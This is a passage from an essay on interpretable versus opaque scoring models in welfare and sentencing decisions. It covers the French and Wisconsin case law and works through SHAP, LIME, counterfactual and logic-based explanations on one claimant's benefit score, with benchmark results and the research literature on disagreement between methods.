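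The Council upheld the law subject to conditions. The authority must mention the algorithm in its decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. It must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

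A neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its rules, so it passes that last test. It may still fail the requirement for a detailed and intelligible explanation, which the Council did not limit to self-learning systems. An authority that wants to rely on an opaque model in France would probably involve an official in the process and argue that the decision does not rest on the algorithm alone.

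An interpretable model can be as unfair as an opaque one, but its opponents can identify the unfair part. French courts are now considering a real system quite like the one in the claimant's case. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the family branch of the French welfare system analyses the data of more than 32 million people every month and calculates over 13 million suspicion scores, which it uses to select people for checks. Twenty-five organisations are asking the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm under data protection and discrimination law. They can name factors that raise the score, such as a low income, unemployment or disability benefits. The campaigners had obtained the source code of earlier versions, which were logistic regressions, meaning weighted sums converted into a probability.

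### A secret score at sentencing

American courts have been more permissive. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors had charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, the secret commercial risk tool, which gave Loomis high scores on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

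Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose calculation the vendor kept secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. It noted that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of his earlier arrests, which he could check and correct. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. He could not find out how much each answer counted toward the scores, but the judges thought due process did not require that.

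They did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports, the sentencing judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

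- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge should act on them. A judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority defendants, and that nobody will say how it was calculated, still doesn't know how much to lower it. The requirement of independent reasons is more useful, although a judge who has seen a high score may find such reasons more easily. The sentencing judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If so, the scores did no harm, but it is unclear why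 he needed them.

The court wrote its warnings for a tool whose workings were secret. For an opaque tool, the court would have to warn that nobody, including the vendor, knows how the factors combine.

Based on these legal sources, a benefits authority can probably use a fixed opaque model as long as a person really makes the decision. It then has to consider what it would lose by choosing an interpretable model instead.

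### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, though engineers often assume it must be. Her claim is mainly about tabular data, where the columns have meaningful headings such as income or number of late reports. Once such data is properly prepared, she says, complicated methods often perform no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she and her colleagues tried differed in performance by at most 1%. They gained far more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and starting again, which an opaque model would have made harder.

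Her best-known example is a rule list that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that police will arrest a person within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

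The algorithm behind the list makes the price of readability explicit. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A benefits authority could set λ the same way and defend its choice publicly.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a similar result in 2018, using records of 7,214 defendants from the same county. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 65.4% of cases. A logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, was right in 66.8%. A more flexible, non-linear model with seven inputs was right in 65.2%, so neither more inputs nor more complexity helped. However, COMPAS gets about a third of cases wrong, so matching it is not a demanding standard. The result shows that new arrests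 are hard to predict from this kind of record, and it may not generalise to outcomes that follow more regular patterns.

### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also has a theoretical reason for expecting a good readable model to exist. Often many quite different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model *f*\*:

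error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε.

If many models predict an outcome about equally well, some of them are probably simple. This does not guarantee that an interpretable one exists for any particular dataset, so someone has to search for it. The search is more likely to succeed when the outcome is noisy, because then no model can predict it much better than the others.

Two models that are each right in 90% of cases can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. Another model, just as accurate, might have scored the claimant at 0.55. An authority that cites its model's 90% accuracy has therefore not explained why it used that model rather than an equally accurate one that would have left her payments alone.

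### What recent benchmarks show

Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, which are more flexible than a points table but still readable in principle. An additive model learns a separate curve for each input, then adds up the values it reads from the curves. Suppose the authority replaced its scoring model with an additive one that gave the claimant the same score. Her income mismatch might contribute 1.3, her late reports 0.7 and her changes of address 0.2, with a baseline of −1.2. The total is 1.0, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts to a score of 0.73. If she was late only because she was in hospital, an official can remove the 0.7 and see the score fall to 0.57, well below the threshold.

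A plain additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Some versions therefore add a surface for selected pairs of inputs. In *BAM* (Koike, 2026), a linear model predicting hourly bicycle rentals had a typical error of 142 bicycles, an additive model without pairs 100, and one with pairs 49. People rent bicycles at different hours on working days and weekends, so a single curve for the hour cannot fit both. The differences were much smaller on the paper's classification tasks, which are closer to the claimant's case.

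The usual opaque alternative is a set of boosted trees, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Additive models perform well against boosted trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That study compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. Billa and colleagues also tested interpretable methods against one another on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. An authority that tries one interpretable method and gives up therefore has not shown that interpretable models fail on its data. However, additive models lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate, according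 to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

Since Rudin wrote, a stronger competitor has appeared, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network already trained on a great many tables. It takes in the authority's past cases together with the new one and predicts the outcome directly. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical lead over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar average lead for an earlier TabPFN model over XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on some medical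 datasets and lost by about three points on two collections of intensive-care records.

The table summarizes some of these results and includes a 2019 comparison by the Microsoft researchers who develop the explainable boosting machine, a leading additive method. In their rows and Koike's, the score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a gap of 0.02 does not mean two more wrong decisions in every hundred.

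| Data | Simpler or older model | Competitor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Additive model, 0.928 | Boosted trees, 0.927 | Microsoft researchers |
| Credit card fraud | Additive model, 0.981 | Boosted trees, 0.981 | Microsoft researchers |
| Census income | Logistic regression, 0.907 | Additive model with pairs, 0.929 | Koike |
| Diabetes survey | Logistic regression, 0.825 | Additive model with pairs, 0.831 | Koike |
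| 49 classification datasets | Boosted trees, 0.828 | TabPFN, 0.854 | *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* |
| Heart disease | Boosted trees, 0.885 | TabPFN-3, 0.901 | *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* |
| Intensive care (eICU) | Boosted trees, 0.792 | TabPFN-3, 0.759 | *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* |

Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees but less well against the best models of 2026. If additive models roughly equal boosted trees and foundation models beat boosted trees by two to four points, an authority with a modest amount of data might lose about that much by choosing an interpretable model. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different datasets. The loss is probably smaller for the claimant's authority, because its model has only three inputs and an additive model with pairwise terms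 can capture everything except an effect that depends on all three at once.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if its performance gain is statistically significant and relevant in practice. It also cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining loss still matters in legal decisions, because it means the simple model gets some people's cases wrong.

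### Where a readable model falls behind

Photographs, recordings and texts, by contrast, have no sensible columns to give points to, because a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best face recognition software in 2014 failed to find a person who was in the database in about 4% of searches. By 2018, after developers had switched to deep neural networks, the figure was 0.2%. Software that compares voices has moved to neural networks too. A court that insisted on an interpretable model for such evidence would be choosing one that makes more mistakes, some of which would count against innocent people.

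*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, disputes this for images. It cites methods that are much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on hard benchmarks. Some of them classify a bird, for example, by comparing parts of the picture with parts of known examples, and show the user which parts they matched. This is helpful, but a neural network still decides which parts count as similar, and nobody can trace how it does so. Under the definition used here, only the last step of these methods is interpretable.

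The choice is less clear for DNA mixtures, such as a sample from a knife that several people have touched. An older method lists the genetic variants in the sample and calculates what share of the population could have contributed to it. An expert can explain that in a few minutes, but the method ignores the strength of each signal and becomes unreliable when some of a contributor's variants are missing. Newer software weighs a huge number of possible combinations of contributors and calculates how much better the evidence fits if the suspect is a contributor. The developer can publish every equation, but no person could follow the whole calculation for one sample. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president criticised the older method and called the newer programs a major improvement, but asked for more testing on complex mixtures.

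Language models currently have no readable equivalent. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with almost all connection weights set to zero. They could then isolate the few connections that performed a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string of computer code. The models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Other researchers have built text classifiers that score a text on named concepts and then decide from those scores, with accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers. But an opaque network still produces the concept scores, so this method has the same weakness as the one for images.

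None of these interpretable models could summarise a claimant's file. An authority that doesn't want to depend on an opaque language model for the summary has to change the procedure, for instance by having the official read the file or using the model only to find documents in it. Alternatively, it could keep the summary and drop the recommendation.

### Whether people understand what they can read

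An interpretable model is worth its drawbacks only if somebody reads and understands it. In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models for two public policy problems, partly by asking them to anticipate a model's output and name its most important input. People understood opaque models with added explanations about as well as interpretable ones, and extra information about a model sometimes confused them. The study also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

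In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a small model's inputs and weights were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a big mistake. The researchers suspected information overload.

Koike has a similar complaint about additive models themselves, whose curves and surfaces can be too jagged for anyone to check against knowledge of the subject. His alternative allows only simple hill-shaped or valley-shaped surfaces. With 15 of these surfaces, it performed close to ordinary additive models on most of his tasks. On the bicycle data, its typical error was 66, between those of the plain additive model and the one with pairs.

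These findings concern people who look at a model briefly. A claimant's lawyer or an expert has more time and a strong motive to find a mistake, and a court can ask them to explain how they reached their conclusions. The findings probably do apply to an official who handles dozens of files a day.

### The choice in the claimant's case

Suppose the authority tests both kinds of model on past claims where it knows the right answer. The opaque model gets 90% right and an additive model gets 88%. Over 10,000 claims, the opaque model would make 1,000 errors and the additive model 1,200. If half of each model's errors come from flagging honest claimants and half from missing overpayments, the additive model would flag 600 honest people instead of 500 and miss 100 more overpayments.

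The 100 extra people the additive model wrongly flags matter as much as the claimant does. The authority can justify the model to them only if officials, claimants and courts correct enough of its errors to make up the difference. If they correct 5% of the opaque model's wrongful flags, 475 remain. To reduce the additive model's 600 wrongful flags to the same number, they would have to correct about 21% of them. If the gap in accuracy were six points instead of two, they would have to correct about 41%. Appeals won't uncover the overpayments that either model misses, because people who aren't flagged have no reason to appeal.

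A readable model probably won't raise the rate of correction from one in twenty to one in five through individual appeals, because many people who lose a benefit never appeal. Typing errors are also only a weak argument for a readable model here. Rudin points out that when officials enter more than 130 items for each person and get 1% of them wrong, most people's files will contain a mistake. With three items, only about 3% of files will contain one, whichever model is used. This is a reason to prefer few inputs, whether or not the model is readable. A readable model does let the claimant see at once whether a mistake took her over the threshold.

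The larger gain is likely to come from errors that affect a whole group. If the additive model adds 0.2 for each change of address, a reader can see this before the authority has scored anyone, and can ask whether it wrongly raises the scores of people leaving temporary housing. Removing or limiting that one curve could correct a hundred wrongful flags without any appeals. With the opaque model, the authority might find the same problem only after thousands of decisions. So if the gap is two points or less, the authority has good reason to choose the additive model, provided it has someone examine the curves. If the gap is six points, it would need evidence that people catch enough additional errors to make up the difference.

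The authority can do this calculation only if it has built both models. Rudin proposes two rules that would make authorities compare them. The stricter rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Even without such a rule, the claimant's lawyer should ask for the comparison, and an authority that never made one will find it hard to argue that it needed an opaque model.

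## Explaining the output of a scoring model

Suppose the authority keeps its opaque model and the claimant asks why it gave her a score of 0.73. Nobody can find the answer by inspecting the model, so the authority has to run it on altered versions of her data and build an explanation from the resulting scores. Some methods divide the score among the inputs, some look for a change that would have altered the result, and some look for the inputs that were enough to guarantee it. These are different kinds of explanation, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

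### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its score as the earnings.

The formula requires a score for every subset of the inputs. The model cannot run with an input missing, so the SHAP program fills each gap with values from a reference group of other people and averages the resulting scores. Let v(S) be this average when the inputs in the set S keep the claimant's values. The reference group could be all claimants or only those whom officials had already flagged for a check, and the table gives v for both. Officials flag files for many reasons, including tip-offs, so the average score in the flagged group is below the threshold of 0.70.

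| Inputs that keep the claimant's values | v, all claimants | v, flagged claimants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Income mismatch | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Late reports | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Address changes | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Income mismatch, late reports | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Income mismatch, address changes | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Late reports, address changes | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the Shapley value of input *i* as

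φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is a weight. If the program adds the inputs one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Three inputs have six possible orders. Using all claimants as the reference group, the income mismatch comes first in two of the orders and adds 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. In one order it follows only the late reports and adds 0.30, and in one it follows only the address changes and adds 0.25. In the other two it comes last and adds 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average:

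(2 × 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.35) / 6 = 0.275.

The same calculation gives 0.165 for the late reports and 0.090 for the address changes. The three values add up to 0.53, the gap between the claimant's score and the average score of 0.20. The authority could therefore tell her that the income mismatch accounts for about half of that gap.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that it is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the properties usually claimed for Shapley values, including that the shares add up to the whole, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that contributes nothing gets zero. But the Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen the value function v, which depends on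 the reference group.

### The same claimant in different company

With the flagged claimants as the reference group, the Shapley values are about 0.023 for the income mismatch, 0.108 for the late reports and 0.048 for the address changes. The income mismatch drops from first place to last, and the late reports become the main reason, although the model and the claimant are the same. This is probably because most flagged claimants also have large mismatches, so hers hardly sets her apart.

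Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored higher than claimants in general, and the other why she scored higher than people already under suspicion. Even in a simple weighted sum, an input's contribution depends on the reference group. According to the formula in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, an input's Shapley value in such a model is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the reference group's average. If each late report adds 0.05 and the claimant sent in three, her late reports contribute 0.10 when the reference group averages one and 0.025 when it averages 2.5.

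According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data for SHAP has a negligible effect as long as the data resemble the model's training data. This would favour using all claimants here, which is a sensible default, but it does not settle which comparison matters legally. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. The American commentary on credit refusals compares a refused applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. A court or regulator could likewise choose a group for benefits cases. This would stop the authority from picking a group after seeing the results, although the chosen group would not be the only valid one.

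### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a different kind of feature attribution called LIME. The program invents many people who resemble the claimant, with a slightly larger mismatch, say, or one late report fewer, and runs the opaque model on each of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the scores by minimising

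Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where *f*(z) is the opaque model's score for the invented person *z*, and the weight *w*(z) is larger the more *z* resembles the claimant. The program can also add a penalty that keeps *g* short.

Suppose the fit for the claimant adds 0.05 for each late report, 0.04 for each change of address and 0.02 for each €100 of income mismatch. These figures describe how small changes to her own data would affect her score, whereas the Shapley values compare her with other people. The units also affect which input appears most important. If the authority quotes the mismatch per €1,000, its figure becomes 0.20 and it appears to be the main reason. Programs can put the inputs on a common scale first, but somebody has to choose that scale and decide how far the invented people may differ from the claimant. If they may differ widely, a weighted sum may fit the model badly, so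 the authority should report how closely *g* reproduces the model's scores.

### Finding a change that would have altered the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without opening the model. Their program looks for an altered input *x′* that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

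where *y′* is the score the person would have needed and *d* measures how far *x′* is from her real data *x*. The program raises λ until the new score is close enough to *y′*.

The claimant might get this answer: "If you had sent in two reports late instead of three, your score would have been 0.68, and the system would not have passed your file on for a recommendation." The Court of Justice has suggested that this kind of information may be enough for a credit profile. Anyone who can run the model can check the new score by running it once, and the score does not depend on a reference group. The answer may also help her appeal, for example if she was in hospital when the third report was due.

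The explanation is accurate but selective. Reducing her income mismatch by €200 might also have been enough, with a score of 0.69. Which change the program returns depends on how it compares €200 with one late report. Wachter and her co-authors suggested dividing each change by the input's typical spread. If the typical spread is one for late reports and €150 for the income mismatch, the changes are 1 and 1.33, so the program returns the late report. If the spread of the mismatch is €250, its change is 0.8 and the program returns the mismatch instead.

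A model with more inputs can have very many counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in a set of German credit records with 20 inputs. It also reports that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model still worked for another that had reached the same decision. An authority that sends only one counterfactual should therefore say that there are others, and preferably give one for every input that could have changed the result by itself.

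### Finding the inputs that guaranteed the result

Logic-based methods look for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the result, whatever values the other inputs take. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as such a set from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how a program finds one. The program starts with all the inputs fixed at the person's values and frees them one at a time. If some combination of values for the freed inputs changes the result, the program fixes the latest input again. Otherwise, it leaves that input out of the explanation.

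An abductive explanation of the claimant's result must guarantee a score above 0.70. The table shows that with her income mismatch and late reports held fixed, her average score over other claimants' address changes is 0.60. At least one number of address changes must therefore bring her score below 0.70, so those two inputs do not guarantee the result. The other two pairs have averages of 0.50 and 0.38, so they do not guarantee it either. The only abductive explanation consists of all three inputs.

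This is useful to her because an error in any one of the three could have put her over the threshold. It also matters if a judge rules that moving house is not a ground for stopping benefits, because the authority then cannot argue that her score would have stayed above 0.70 no matter how often she had moved.

Other claimants' scores may have several explanations. A very large income mismatch might be enough to put someone's score above 0.70 whatever his other data were, and his late reports and address changes might also be enough without the mismatch. *Slice and Explain* (2026) confirms that different minimal sets of inputs can justify the same output. An authority that found both explanations could mention only the mismatch, which is easier to defend.

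The guarantee covers the model's result but not its confidence in that result, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out. For neural networks, methods such as the one in *FAME* (2026) guarantee the result only within a chosen range around the person's data. The search takes a lot of computation on larger networks, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls scaling it up a major challenge. A program can save time by checking only a sample of people, but then the choice of group matters again. For example, the average score among the flagged claimants, with the claimant's late reports and address changes held fixed, is 0.71. If nobody in that group had an income mismatch small enough to bring her score below 0.70, the program would leave income out of her explanation.

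### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. 21 of them had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared mainly about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

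The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on four datasets. One set of tests used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Methods disagreed even more about news texts, where each word is an input, but SHAP and LIME gave very similar rankings for regions of photographs. In a separate online study, the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

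One reply is that practitioners should expect less of these methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal among several in checking a model, and proposes training models so that the methods agree about them. This may well help developers, but agreement between methods is weaker evidence for a tribunal when the developer trained the model to produce it.

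Repeated runs of a single method can also give different explanations of the same score. The number of averages that SHAP needs doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for 20, so SHAP programs usually calculate only a sample of them. They often sample the reference group as well. Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 reference people. For a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, the usual top input stayed first in about 96% of runs. Rankings could change even when the model was very confident in its prediction.

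The team recommends reporting the results of several runs, and an authority could hardly object to the time this takes. In the team's example of a slow calculation, one graphics processor took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, five runs for one appeal would take less than a minute. For the claimant's model, the authority could avoid sampling by using the whole reference group and all eight averages.

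Retraining is another source of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain it, and free of ties. It reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and proposes averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting some ties. This would suit a general statement about what matters most in the authority's system, because next year's version might contradict a ranking based on a single model. It suits the claimant less well, because only one of the averaged models scored her.

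### What an attribution does not prove

A Shapley value of 0.275 for the income mismatch does not imply that a slightly smaller mismatch would have lowered the score, though a lawyer may assume it does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the score and the reference average. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each input gets the share it would get alone.

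Suppose an expert has only the SHAP values and must say whether the score rises or falls with the mismatch near the claimant's data. Call her sensitivity the rate at which she recognises models whose score rises, and her specificity the rate at which she recognises models whose score falls, each measured for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

She could do as well without looking at the values. If she answered "rises" at random 70% of the time, her sensitivity would be 0.7 and her specificity 0.3.

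The proof constructs pairs of models that give the mismatch the same Shapley value, even though one model's score can rise with the mismatch near the claimant while the other's falls. A model can combine any behaviour near the claimant with any Shapley value, because its designer can adjust the scores of people far from her until the averages produce that value. The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and an input with more than a few possible values. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour can be recovered from the attributions.

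Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about the hardest cases might matter little in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

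Their alternative is to run the model many times and examine its outputs. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The claimant's model is easier to examine because the authority could score every combination of inputs. There are 14,443 combinations if income mismatches range from zero to €5,000 in steps of €50, with up to 12 late reports and up to ten address changes.

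Létoffé and colleagues object to SHAP for a different reason, which is that it can give a value of 0 to an input that alone guarantees the output. In one of their examples, a model has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. For a person with both inputs at 1, A alone guarantees the output. Yet if all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.25. SHAP averages the effect of fixing A at this person's value before B and after B. Fixing A first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel out.

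They quote other researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its demonstrated effectiveness and more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence is that the zero is correct as an average and misleads only readers who take it to mean that A played no part. *The Explanation Game* (2025) defends Shapley's formula but faults SHAP's choice of v. In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the result and 0 if they don't. For the claimant, only the full set guarantees a score above 0.70, so each input gets one third.

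So her main reason is the income mismatch, the late reports or neither, depending on the calculation. When Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets, the average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the datasets with the highest overlap, although short lists overlap more easily.

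### When the authority chooses the explanation

Developers looking for a bug want an accurate explanation, but an authority defending its decision also wants one that the claimant cannot easily attack. Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes, because the authority can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, and each choice may look reasonable by itself. Defenders of the methods can reply that the methods give different results because they measure different things, but Bordt and colleagues object that an interested party then decides what to measure.

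In one experiment on diabetes records, a linear model and a set of decision trees made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. In another, on breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random answers. A convincing chart is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything. A developer can also build a model that relies on an improper factor without methods like SHAP revealing it.

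Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for an expert with access to the model, but a claimant writing her first appeal has none, and a counterfactual gives her something specific to dispute. The authority would have less discretion if it had to fix its method, settings and reference group before any dispute began, though it could still choose among equally accurate models.

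### Using an explanation before a tribunal

A tribunal should accept each method only for the question it answers.

| Method | What it can support | What it cannot support | What the authority must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much of the gap between her score and this group's average the input accounts for | That changing the input would have changed the result, or that an input with a value of zero played no part | The reference group and the reason for choosing it, any sampling, and the results of repeated runs |
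| LIME | Roughly how a small change in the input moves her score | What a large change would do | How the program created and weighted the invented people, the scale of each input, and how well the fit matches the model |
| Counterfactual | That this version of the model returns a particular score after this change alone | That this was the only or the main reason, or that the official would have decided differently | The distance measure, the model version, and the other counterfactuals found |
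| Logic-based | That these inputs guaranteed the result over a stated range | How far above the threshold she was, or that no other set was sufficient | The range or sample checked, and any other sets found |

None of these methods shows that the score was accurate or that the claimant received too much money.

The authority should first repeat the calculation at least five times with different random samples and report how often the main reason changed. If it changed often, the authority should not name a main reason.

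It can also run a deletion test, which replaces one input with other people's values and measures how far the score falls. With all claimants as the reference group, the claimant's score falls from 0.73 to an average of 0.38 when the income mismatch is replaced, 0.50 for the late reports and 0.60 for the address changes. These drops rank the inputs in the same order as the first set of SHAP values. With the flagged claimants as the reference group, the averages are 0.71, 0.62 and 0.68 respectively, which gives the same order as the second set. Both sets pass, so the test can expose a mistake in the calculation but cannot show which reference group was right. A stricter version, which Krishna and colleagues describe, retrains the model without the top-ranked inputs. Because this produces a different model, it is better for assessing a method in advance than for explaining one person's score.

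Finally, the authority should compare the results of different explanation methods. The comparison has to suit the number of inputs, since any two lists of the top three inputs will contain the same ones if the model has only three. In the claimant's case, the direction of each input's effect is more informative. All three inputs have positive Shapley values with both reference groups and positive weights in LIME's fit, and the logic-based check shows that each could have changed the result. The authority can therefore say with some confidence that all three counted against her. It has much less support for saying that the income mismatch was the main reason, and should say so only if it names the group it compared her with.

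### Justifying the decision instead

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski doubts that people affected by a decision need technical explanations. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of SHAP and LIME, because they are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. He wants the decision-maker to justify the decision by giving the facts, the relevant legal provisions and the reasoning that connects them. He argues that a bank should not simply cite a score, just as a Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply note the expert's conclusion. Bordt and colleagues report a similar view from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reads data protection law as requiring a justification of automated decisions rather than an account of their heuristics.

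A justification to the claimant might read: "Your employer reported wages that you did not declare, and the regulations allow us to stop payment in that case." She can answer this by showing that the wages belong to someone else. To give this justification, the authority must also produce evidence of an overpayment, which it could not get from a breakdown of how much each input contributed to the score.

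But an official can write a good justification after a score has persuaded him. If the address changes took the claimant over the threshold, a letter about undeclared wages would hide that. A claimant who suspects an improper factor needs to know what influenced the official. The GDPR also requires the authority to explain the principles it actually applied, which a justification can leave out. The authority should therefore give her both a justification and an explanation of what led to the decision. If it cannot justify stopping her payments without mentioning the score, it has used the score as evidence against her.

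## Explaining the output of a language model

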